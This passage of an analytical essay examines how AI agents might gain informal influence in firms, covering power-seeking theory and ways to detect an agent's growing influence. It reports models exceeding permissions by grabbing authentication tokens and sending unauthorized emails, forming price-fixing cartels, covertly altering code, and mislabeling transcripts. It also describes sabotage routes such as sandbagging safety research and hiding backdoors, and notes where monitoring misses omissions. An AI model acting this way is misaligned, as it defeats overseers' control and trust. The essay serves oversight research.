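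Written procedures worked better. Anthropic required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy is useful because procedures and checklists provide institutional memory. Procedures also leave less to the agent's judgment, so persistent customers have less opportunity to sway it. This rule weakened the people asking for favors, just as written rules would have weakened Crozier's maintenance workers.

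Human checks did not cover every way staff could influence the shop. Claudius could buy things only through a person, but it also lost money on discounts and refunds, which did not require it to buy anything. Once, an employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organization had voted to name the new AI manager "Big Dawg", and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control. They noticed the mistake because the announcement was absurd, and they might have missed a more plausible claim, such as a false report that a director had approved a supplier.

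The staff were deliberately testing Claudius and enjoying it, so the number of concessions they won doesn't indicate how customers or colleagues would normally treat an agent. But the project does show how influence can pass through an agent. Suppose a supplier learns that a finance department's invoice agent responds well to friendly, persistent emails. The agent begins to describe that supplier's surcharges as justified, and the manager, who has stopped checking, approves them. An audit that measured only her reliance on the agent would miss the supplier's influence over what the agent tells her.

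Such mistakes should become rarer as models improve. Claudius was already much better at ordinary sales in the second phase. At Andon Market, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, but a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on December 2, 2026, shows the newer Claude Fable 5.2 named on the tablet there. An agent that made fewer mistakes would be harder to exploit, but people would also be less wary of it.

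People can start to scrutinize an agent less before it is fully reliable. In the second phase, Anthropic noticed that its employees were testing Claudius less and that having an AI-run business in the office had become "surprisingly normal". It brought in Wall Street Journal reporters to keep looking for weaknesses, and they too found ways to get things for free.

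## Arguments about whether agents would seek influence and how far it could spread

Neither shop agent seems to have sought influence. Claudius gave in to persistent customers, and Luna hardly used its authority over its staff. Some researchers nevertheless expect more capable agents to seek influence, because it helps with almost any goal. Others argue that people could lose control of important decisions even if no agent sought influence, because competition would push firms to hand those decisions to agents. Still others think power would pass instead to the people who design, configure and sell the agents.

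### Whether most goals give a reason to gain power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same things, such as money, information and staying in operation, because these help with so many goals. For example, an agent meant to pay a firm's bills on time can do so only while it is running, and might do better with access to more of the firm's systems.

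Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. Their agent moves between states of its environment and collects a reward in each, and its goal is the list of rewards. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

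Here, V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onward, and γ is a discount factor, as in Oberman's model. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can choose between two states to stay in, the state it chooses from has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

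Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals, the best action is one that keeps more options open. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or settle in one of three other states, and each of the four states has a different reward. The rewards can be assigned in 24 ways, each representing a different goal. Shutdown has the highest reward in only 6 of them, so avoiding it is best for the other 18. The proof covers agents that act perfectly, and Turner and colleagues left trained systems to later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the result to many other ways of making decisions.

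In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects that counting possible goals reveals little about any particular agent. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a robber's values, and adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more rearrangements of his values that favor crime. But these possibilities don't make him more likely to commit a crime. Developers don't assign an agent's goals at random either, so the share of possible goals that favor avoiding shutdown is a poor guide to what a trained agent will do.

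Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the theorem's logic most agents should go there. If they would go, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they would stay out, because a sensible agent sees that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting options is also a bad way to predict whether agents resist shutdown.

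Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with most goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gaining informal influence in a firm requires much less extreme behavior. An agent unwilling to harm anyone could still leave an awkward fact out of a memo, so doubts about the catastrophic claim don't rule out this kind of influence. But the objection to counting goals applies to small amounts of power as well as large ones, so the theorem does not show that an invoice agent would try to make itself needed.

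Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option allows everything another does, and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to take it. Real choices are rarely this simple, because most open some possibilities and close others.

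Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. His proof holds for any number of outcomes above two. For example, four suppliers might be equally likely to win a contract, and an agent can gain the power either to rule out one supplier, which leaves the others a one-in-three chance each, or to raise one supplier's chance to one in two, which leaves the others one in six each. An agent that objects to only one supplier prefers the power to rule it out, because that guarantees an acceptable result, while the other power gives only a five-in-six chance. An agent that wants one particular supplier prefers to raise that supplier's chance to one in two, because ruling out a competitor would raise it only to one in three. Someone who doesn't know the agent's goal therefore can't predict which power it would seek.

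Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behavior best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. It predicts much less when the agent has many competitors, because seeking power is then risky and means giving up other things. An agent in a finance department is in this second situation, since it works among managers, auditors and administrators who can switch it off.

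An agent could gain power without taking it from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each therefore has complete power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Bales similarly points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if AI systems might seize vast power, it doesn't follow that humans would lose theirs.

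### What tests of recent models found

These arguments don't settle what trained agents will do, so tests of actual models are stronger evidence. In a February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. But the company had also seen the model exceed its permissions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the model occasionally sent unauthorized emails to complete tasks, and in internal pilot use it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give access to other systems.

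Taking keys to finish a job is the kind of behavior that instrumental convergence predicts, but an overeager employee might also borrow a colleague's login to get work done. The report gives no sign that the model tried to keep the access after finishing a task, which would be stronger evidence that it sought power.

Claude Fable 5 made a more deliberate attempt to gain power in one of Andon Labs' business simulations. NeuronFeed reports that it planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control prices. By Emerson's rule, that dependence would give it power over the competitor. In separate simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, although chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Dominating a rival is also an obvious way to succeed in a business simulation, so the result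 is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if its job were to match invoices to orders.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put models from several companies into high-stakes simulations as autonomous agents. Some models covertly changed code, some helped users commit fraud, and some mislabeled transcripts to shape what happened later. The mislabeling is closest to informal influence, because an agent that sorts records has no authority over the decisions others base on them. These cases show that models can act this way in scenarios researchers built, but they don't measure how often agents do so in ordinary work.

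They do weaken one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked the model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up cancer research, and cites its refusal as a sign that language models understand the limits of a badly stated goal. But a model that gives the right answer in conversation may act differently as an agent with a task to finish.

Anthropic called the overall risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a rating of very low alignment risk for Fable 5 and reported no new concerning alignment properties. The tests support the claim that models sometimes take access, conceal what they do or create dependence when it helps with the task at hand, a narrower claim than instrumental convergence.

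### How people could lose influence without agents seeking it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system trying to take it. Their argument can be read as applying Emerson's rule to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because they need human work to run. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of the economy, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content.

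Competition then reduces this need for people. Suppose managers at two wholesalers read every invoice. If one company lets its agent approve most of them and uses the savings to lower its prices, the other has to follow or lose customers, even if both would rather keep their managers reading. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to let AI make decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, since companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind. Firms may also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, which would leave them with fewer alternatives to the agent even before it could do the job well.

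Strikes, boycotts and the threat of unrest become less effective as firms and governments need people less. People's loss of influence can spread, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Eventually, people might no longer be able to command resources or affect what happens, even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

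Sharma and colleagues connect this argument to individual reliance. If teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone but produced work that no longer reflected human values, more and more of the work that matters to an economy and a culture would drift away from what people want.

Simulations offer some support for the claim that agents could gain influence without a drive for power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an AI assistant helps one of two people in a small simulated world. The other person lost power in 27% to 96% of the settings, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, though a more capable assistant did not always make the loss worse. Similarly, an office agent that is good at getting one director's meetings into everyone's calendar leaves less time for other people's meetings. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even competition is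 unnecessary, because a single agent constrained to protect people's welfare could rationally leave them with authority in name only.

One objection is that people would still own the AI systems and receive the profits. When Wiblin raised this in an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, Duvenaud replied that competition creates a race to the bottom even if each person's AI is perfectly aligned with its owner. Ownership is also a form of formal authority, and Aghion and Tirole noted that shareholders have only limited control over their own boards. Still, shareholders have strong reasons to keep enough control to collect their profits, and they could use their own AI advisers to monitor their companies. The objection is therefore fairly strong for people who own a lot but weak for those who live on wages.

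Another objection is that governments, markets and culture keep one another in check. Kulveit and colleagues reply that using one to correct another can move the problem from one to the other. If a state taxed AI companies and paid the money out to citizens, they would have an income, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

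*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. In some versions, AI also erodes the political and economic systems that AI companies depend on for chips, electricity and customers, which makes uninterrupted progress doubtful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, values the gradual disempowerment paper mainly for showing how competition makes misaligned AI and concentrated power more dangerous. On this reading, competition worsens other threats but may not be a separate route to catastrophe.

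Competition also penalizes bad decisions. A wholesaler whose agent pays fraudulent invoices loses money, and a rival whose managers still read the invoices would gain customers. The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore favors delegating decisions that agents make well. It favors harmful delegation mainly when the harm falls on someone outside the firm, such as a small supplier, or arrives years later, when no one at the firm can still do the work.

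### Power that passes to designers and vendors

Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that power struggles continue in organizations that use agents, but the main source of leverage moves to whoever controls an agent's objective and permissions. He builds on the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished the formal right to give a command from the probability that people will obey it. On this view, an invoice agent has no more power of its own than a lock does, so a worried firm should watch whoever controls the agent rather than the agent itself.

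Shariff proposes to measure how far a firm's documented authority differs from how people actually make decisions. He would compare decision logs with the official rules, map who influences whom, question staff in a structured way, and separately audit who controls each agent's design. He has not yet tested the method, so his proposal does not show that power lies with designers.

A firm could compare these explanations by changing one part of the arrangement at a time. For example, if its invoice agent began putting more and more small suppliers' bills on hold, the firm could rerun old invoices with different instructions, a different model or an empty memory, then check whether it can keep to the change in practice.

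| Where the influence lies | What the firm would find |
|---|---|
| Staff who configure the agent | New instructions change which bills the agent holds, in the way the staff expected |
| The vendor | The pattern began with a model update, and the vendor's other customers see it too |
| Nobody in particular | The pattern comes from old notes and habits, or the firm restores human checks and drops them again because its rivals spend less |
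| The agent itself | The agent's choices keep it needed, even where its instructions point the other way |

More than one of these arguments can be true at once. A vendor may shape what the agent treats as suspicious, while competition keeps the firm from paying anyone to check. Control over the settings can also give an administrator only formal authority. An administrator who can rewrite every instruction but can't predict how a new wording will affect 400 invoices a week has less real authority than Shariff's argument implies.

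If designers hold the power, a firm can identify them, limit their rights and review their changes, as it would with any influential employee. If competition is the cause, a firm that fixes the problem alone will fall behind, so the remedy has to come from regulation or agreements between firms.

### From one firm to catastrophic harm

A firm that loses track of why it pays its bills has a problem, but not a catastrophic one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its influence over its long-term future and any realistic way to regain it. The paper traces a path in which people hand over important decisions, gradually lose the ability to act, and then lose the means of restoring that ability. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not show permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the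 right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement.

Influence could spread from one firm to many because thousands of firms can use the same model. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance that their agent develops a particular bad tendency. If the chances are independent, about ten firms will be affected, and it is almost impossible that 100 will be. If all the firms use one model and the tendency comes from that model, there is a 1% chance that every firm will be affected, and otherwise none will. The average number of affected firms is ten in both cases. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about the risk of simultaneous failure in essential institutions that share models or infrastructure. Different instructions, different memories and competition among vendors make the agents less alike.

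Agents could also brief and check one another, so that a mistake passes through several of them before a person sees it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting the first target meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

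A single agent generally leaned further toward safety than a team of one project manager and eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. More capable models do not always show larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest one on another task.

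Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the whole program was safe. When they did find a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. Each agent kept to its assigned part, which is usually what a firm wants, and none was seeking power.

Having the agents review one another's work, or giving them a group chat, did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. This remedy raises a concern about informal influence, because it makes the other agents, and the people relying on them, depend on a single agent. The experiment used only Anthropic's models and goals that conflicted by design, so teams with achievable goals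 may do better.

Favoritism seems to be a smaller problem than overlooked errors. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, that model rated work less than 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when told a Claude model had written it. But an impartial reviewer can miss the same errors as the author, as happened when Claudius and its AI manager ran on the same model.

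The weakest step in this path is the one from widespread influence to influence that people can't take back. If a thousand firms use the same faulty agent, any of them could discover the fault, and the vendor can then correct it for all. For the harm to become permanent, people would have to miss the problem everywhere or lose the ability to fix it. Neither the experiments on agent teams nor the records of deployed agents come close to showing either of these happening. Permanent harm is easiest to imagine at the companies that build the models, because agents there work on the tools that people would use to correct a fault.

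### AI companies as employers of agents

Anthropic's own staff use its models heavily for coding and generating data. The threat model in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 is that models with this much access to a powerful organization could exploit that access to manipulate decisions or plant security weaknesses in important code. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and lists its eight routes to harm. In one, a model does safety research slightly worse than it could across many tasks. In others, it hides backdoors in code to help future models, or poisons their training data. The last two routes involve other AI developers and decisions in major governments.

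These routes mostly describe sabotage, which suggests an agent with aims of its own. Informal influence could have some of the same results even if the agent has no such aims. If an agent writes the code that filters training data and the engineers seldom read that code, an unnoticed preference in the agent could pass to its successor, which would then write the next filter.

Some of the conditions for this already exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, says that Claude now writes a large majority of the code merged into the company's production systems. Anthropic thinks this has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, so people still seem to limit the pace. The article also says that the company's clearest evaluations no longer detect gains in ability because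 models already do too well on them.

When tests stop being informative, a company has to rely on judgment. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers, and METR found that this conclusion was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They knew the work well, but they also used the model every day. The experiments on reviewers suggest that people who work with an agent do not always notice its mistakes.

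*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic extending offline monitoring, which examines records after the fact, to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such precautions have had gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists the problems covered by Anthropic's August report, including an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Disclosing this makes Anthropic's reports more credible, but the incident also means that the company had at some point lost sight of what some of its agents were doing.

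### Reasons to expect less influence

Firms can log nearly everything an agent does, which no employer could do with Crozier's maintenance workers. This makes open sabotage riskier for an agent and easier to reconstruct afterward. Logs are less useful when an agent influences a decision by choosing which options to list, since a record of what it listed doesn't draw attention to what it left out. Logs also have to be read, and in a company with thousands of agents, the reader will usually be another AI.

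A firm can also replace an agent overnight, so an agent can't protect its position by threatening to leave. Replacement is a weaker check when the new model inherits the old one's notes and inbox, and weaker still if every available model has the same fault.

Agents' visible mistakes have also limited their influence so far, as they did for Google's Team Agent and for Mona in Stockholm. This protection will weaken as models improve, and it may do so while it is still needed, because obvious mistakes tend to disappear before subtle omissions do.

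Human rivals may be the most durable restraint on an agent's influence. A purchasing manager who loses influence to an agent has a reason to collect examples of its bad advice, and so do accountants, unions and competing vendors. Tarsney's argument also suggests that agents with so many competitors would have less reason to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that rivals can object only while they still have a place in the organization. They also point out that AI systems under effective control, unlike human officials, don't build power bases, which gives governments a reason to prefer them. An agent's lack of ambition could therefore lead people to hand it more decisions.

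## Signals that could reveal an agent's growing influence

A firm may have good reasons to hand its agent more decisions, but it should be able to tell when it is doing so. Informal influence is the difference between what people decided and what they would have decided without the agent, so no record shows it directly. A firm can instead track measures that tend to change as influence grows, such as how many mistakes reviewers miss. Each measure can also change for harmless reasons, so the firm has to know what else could explain a change.

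The easiest number to collect is the approval rate, the share of the agent's recommendations that people accept. As with permission prompts in Claude Code, a high rate can mean that the agent is good or that people approve without reading. To tell which, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends looking at how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of the reviews.

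### Signals in review records

The most direct signal is the catch rate, the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers find. The firm keeps a private list of the errors it planted and compares it with the log of reviewers' corrections. For an invoice agent, a planted error could be a memo that recommends paying the same bill twice. The payment system must block the duplicate payment if the manager approves it, so that the test does no harm.

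A drop in the share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch suggests that they are reading less closely. But the share also drops if the mistakes are harder to spot, a new reviewer takes over or the test runs in a busy week. The firm can reduce these problems by planting the same kinds of mistakes each month and comparing similar weeks.

US regulators already require some workers to be tested on cases with known answers. Airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester already knows. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite both examples in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They propose that AI companies similarly plant flaws in their agents' work and report the share that gets past both automated monitors and human reviewers. They also warn that such tests probably overstate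 how much people catch, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A firm should therefore pay more attention to changes in the catch rate than to its level.

A second signal is how often people override the agent on low-stakes and high-stakes decisions. The firm matches its approval log with the invoice amounts and calculates separate override rates for small and large bills. If overrides of large bills become rarer while those of small ones continue, people may be correcting the agent on minor decisions but deferring to it on important ones. Alternatively, the agent may have improved at handling large bills, or more of them may now come from regular vendors. To help distinguish these explanations, someone could recheck a random sample of large bills without seeing the agent's memo.

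*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests checking whether a reviewer takes longer over more complex work and asks for more information when the stakes rise. If she does neither, she has probably stopped reviewing.

How often people choose the agent's first option can reveal option-setting. To measure this, the firm needs the agent's memos, with the options in their original order, and the final decisions. A rising rate suggests that people are letting the agent choose, but the agent may also have become better at putting the best option first. Shuffling the options helps distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the agent rates three suppliers about equally and the firm lists them in random order. If people judged the suppliers only on their merits, they would choose the first one listed about a third of the time. If they choose it 60% of the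 time, the order is affecting their choices.

Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant's agent was covertly assigned an option to favor. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. This suggests that agents can steer choices, but the size of the effect is unclear because some participants would have chosen that option anyway.

Shuffling can't reveal options that the agent left out, so a firm should also count how often people choose something that was not on the agent's list. If they almost never do, either the lists are complete or people have stopped looking beyond them.

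Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's. They propose this mainly to keep reviewers thinking independently, but the records would also show how often the agent changes someone's mind. Suppose a manager does this for 100 randomly chosen invoices and disagrees with the agent on 10. If she switches to the agent's view on 8 of them after reading its memo, the agent changed 8% of her decisions. Some of these switches may be improvements, since the agent may know something she does not.

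### Signals in permissions and procedures

A firm can compare the permissions an agent holds, which are listed in the access system, with those it uses, which appear in the activity log. For example, an agent might hold 40 permissions and have used 12 in the past three months. The 28 unused ones are a security risk but have had no effect on anyone's work. A rise in the number used is a better sign of growing influence than a rise in the number held, because it means work in more systems now passes through the agent. Seasonal work can also raise the number used, since an agent may need some permissions only when the firm closes its annual accounts.

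Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring what agents can do without asking, such as how much computing power they can use for experiments they choose themselves. For an invoice agent, the equivalent would be the total value of the payments it can schedule without approval. Counting permissions can mislead, because a broad one, such as standing permission to run Python programs, counts the same as a narrow one.

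Another signal is the share of changes to an agent's role that the agent itself proposed. A firm can measure this by going through its change requests and chat logs and recording who first suggested each change to the agent's duties, access or approval limits. If the agent proposes a growing share of the changes and people accept most of them, it is helping to shape its own role. Terry Childs gained much of his control over San Francisco's network by proposing a security measure that his managers approved.

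An agent may propose changes to how a firm works simply because someone asked. For example, an agent that handles every invoice can see where work gets stuck, so a manager might ask it how to speed things up. The firm should therefore record whether each proposal was prompted. It should also separately count proposals that would remove a human check, because an agent that suggests 14 of these and only one new check in a year is pushing the firm toward fewer human checks, whatever the reason. These counts will miss some cases, since an employee may present the agent's idea as her own.

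A firm can also count the procedures that only the agent can explain. No existing log contains this number, so the firm has to test for it. Each quarter, it could pick several procedures at random and ask the employee responsible for each one to explain it and handle a case without the agent. If she can't say why the firm pays one vendor in two parts, the reason may be recorded only in the agent's notes. A rising count means the firm depends more on the agent.

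Staff turnover can raise this count even if the agent does nothing new. Employees may also not have understood some procedures before the agent arrived, so the firm should run the first test before installing it. Averages can hide the worst cases. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may take part in most of a company's research while agents carry out every task in one line of research, and they propose flagging such lines separately. Finance staff could likewise understand most of their procedures but leave foreign-currency invoices entirely to the agent.

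### Signals in who communicates with whom

An agent's position in the network of messages and approvals can show how much communication depends on it. To measure this, the firm draws each person and agent as a node and links any two that exchange messages or approvals directly. The agent's betweenness is the share of the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it:

betweenness = (sum, over all pairs of staff, of the share of the pair's shortest paths that run through the agent) / (number of pairs)

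Suppose six employees communicate only through the agent. Six people form 15 pairs, and each pair's only path runs through the agent, so the agent's betweenness is 15/15, or 1. If two of the employees then start writing to each other directly, and two others do the same, the agent's betweenness falls to 13/15, or about 0.87, because those two pairs no longer need it.

Where the new links go matters as much as how many there are. If one employee has direct links to all five others, those five pairs no longer need the agent. The other ten pairs each have two equally short paths, one through the agent and one through her, so each pair adds half a point to the agent's total, which is then 5 out of 15.

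| Direct links among the six staff | Pairs that depend on the agent | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | 1.00 |
| Two links between separate pairs | 13 of 15 | 0.87 |
| One employee linked to the other five | equivalent to 5 of 15 | 0.33 |

If the firm switched off the agent, everyone in the last case could still reach everyone else through that employee, but only two pairs in the second case could still communicate.

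If an agent's betweenness (how often it lies on the shortest path between other members of the communication network) rises over several months, it may be becoming a gatekeeper. But an agent set up as a shared inbox is central by design, so the useful comparison is with its betweenness in the first month after installation. The measure also counts a lunch reminder the same as a payment approval, and it misses in-person conversations. A firm can partly correct for these problems by mapping approvals separately. Brass and Krackhardt found that network position and knowledge of the network were associated with influence among human employees, but their results do not show what level of betweenness is worrying for an agent.

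The firm's records also don't cover what happens inside other organizations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organization no longer directly controls the whole system once its agents deal with those of other organizations. If the firm's invoice agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, the firm can record the messages but not what the supplier's agent does with them.

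The hardest signal to interpret is people moving to channels that the agent cannot read. A firm can count how often staff remove the agent from a chat, withdraw its access to a document or mark a message as hidden from it. It can also check whether discussion of a topic declines in the channels the agent reads. More exclusions or less discussion may mean that people find the agent too influential and want to decide some things without it.

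People may also move conversations away from an agent because they want privacy. In one of the Google teams that Qadri and colleagues studied, the agent posted a link to an unfinished poster before the person making it was ready to show it. Another participant worried that something the agent learned in a chat of 20 people might surface in a chat of 1,500. Either concern could lead people to move a conversation even if the agent had no influence over decisions. Asking people why they moved their conversations is probably more informative than counting how many people did.

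### Withdrawing the agent

An absence test, in which the firm withdraws the agent for a set period, reveals the agent's influence more directly than any of these signals. If the agent handles invoices, for example, the firm first records how many the department normally processes and how many contain mistakes. It then suspends the agent's account and scheduled tasks, and employees do the work from written procedures. They note which tasks slow down or stop, how long recovery takes and which questions nobody can answer.

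Work should slow down when the agent is withdrawn, because the agent was saving labor. If output settles at a lower level after a few days, the firm depends on the agent mainly for labor. If a task stops and does not restart, that suggests the firm depends on the agent for knowledge or access that nobody else has. Withdrawing the agent twice, once with its notes available and once without them, would show how much the firm's dependence is on the notes.

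The test can also measure how much the agent steers people's decisions. The agent could keep writing recommendations during the test but hidden from everyone, and the firm could later compare them with what people decided. If people approved most of the small suppliers' bills that the agent would have put on hold, its recommendations had probably been affecting which suppliers waited for payment.

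US banks have long used a similar test on people. In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), the Federal Reserve tells the banks it supervises that employees in sensitive positions, such as trading and wire transfers, should be away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks at a time, because most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer's continual presence. The Federal Reserve kept the two-week minimum when it revised the guidance on October 1, 2025, to remove references to reputational risk.

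The details carry over well to agents. The Federal Reserve says the absence should last long enough for all pending transactions to clear, and another employee should do the absent person's daily work. The bank must cut off the absent person's remote access, and colleagues should not carry out that person's instructions. For an agent, this would mean suspending its scheduled tasks and stopping other agents from acting on its queued recommendations. The guidance covers people with authority over transactions and those "who can influence or cause such activities to occur", a description that fits an agent that only drafts memos.

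Banks should document any exceptions and tell their internal auditors about them. If a manager asks to exempt an agent because the department can't work without it, the request is evidence of dependence. Smaller banks may rotate duties continuously instead. A small firm could do the same by having people process a random tenth of its invoices each week, which would also keep those people in practice.

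Mandatory leave is an imperfect comparison because it is meant to expose something an employee is hiding, and an agent without aims hides nothing. A bank also usually has a colleague who can do the absent trader's job, but a firm that has used an agent for three years may have no one who can do the agent's work. Replacing the agent with another vendor's for two weeks would test whether the firm can change suppliers, but not whether its staff can still do the work.

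The closest experiment on people who use AI is *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 10 frequent users of AI chatbots in South Korea, six of them students, were asked to stop using the chatbots for four working days. Participants put off or abandoned some tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and often underestimated how long work would take. Some asked other people for help and found them more useful than the AI. The study relied on diaries and interviews and did not measure output.

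The study also shows how a test can understate dependence. One participant would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Another postponed work until the study was over. Employees who know when an absence test will take place can also postpone work, so a firm should schedule the test to include a deadline that nobody can move, such as a payment run.

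Withdrawing an agent does not always reveal that the people who used it have lost ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a call-center study in which the AI assistant sometimes failed. During these outages, workers who had used it handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced, perhaps because they had learned from it. But these workers had still been handling the chats themselves, and a manager who only signs an agent's memos may learn less.

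### One year with the accounts-payable agent

This invented example shows how the signals can work together. Suppose a finance department receives 1,600 invoices a month, 160 of them above $10,000. Its agent makes a recommendation on each invoice, and a manager approves or overrides it. The firm also plants 20 errors a month, not included in the other counts, and regularly tests whether staff can explain its 12 payment procedures.

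| Invented figures | January | May | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Seeded errors caught | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Overrides on invoices above $10,000 | 20 of 160 | 14 of 160 | 8 of 160 | 4 of 160 |
| Procedures only the agent can explain | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The manager overrides 64 recommendations in each of the four months, but the number of overrides that concern large invoices falls from 20 in January to 4 in December. Most of the other 60 in December correct wrong department codes, which she can spot without reading the memo. The approval rate alone would not show this shift. A controller who knew the history of several vendors also left in the summer, and nobody wrote down what he knew.

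The approval rate also doesn't show how many errors get through, because a rate of 96% is consistent with few missed errors or many. If real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, and every override corrects a real error, the firm can estimate the total number of errors by dividing the overrides by the catch rate. In January, 64 overrides at a catch rate of 80% imply 80 errors, of which 16 got through. In December, 64 overrides at 30% imply about 213 errors, of which about 149 got through. The December estimate is probably too high, because department codes are easier to check than the planted errors.

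No single month should cause alarm. With only 20 planted errors, a drop from 16 caught to 13 could easily be chance, although a drop from 16 to 6 is unlikely to be. Each signal also has a harmless explanation. The agent may have improved, which would justify fewer overrides and some reduction in checking, and the controller's departure explains some of the lost knowledge.

To decide between these explanations, the firm could have an experienced accountant recheck 100 large invoices in December without seeing the agent's memos. If she finds one mistake, the manager's lighter checking has done little harm so far, and writing down the five procedures is more urgent. If she finds nine, the manager is approving bad payments, and the firm needs to restore the manager's earlier level of checking first. In either case, taking the agent offline for two weeks in January would show whether the five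 procedures stop or staff can work them out again.

### Which signals researchers have tested

Only some of these signals have a record with AI, and much of that record concerns coding agents or chatbots.

| Signal | Evidence with AI | Evidence or practice with people |
|---|---|---|
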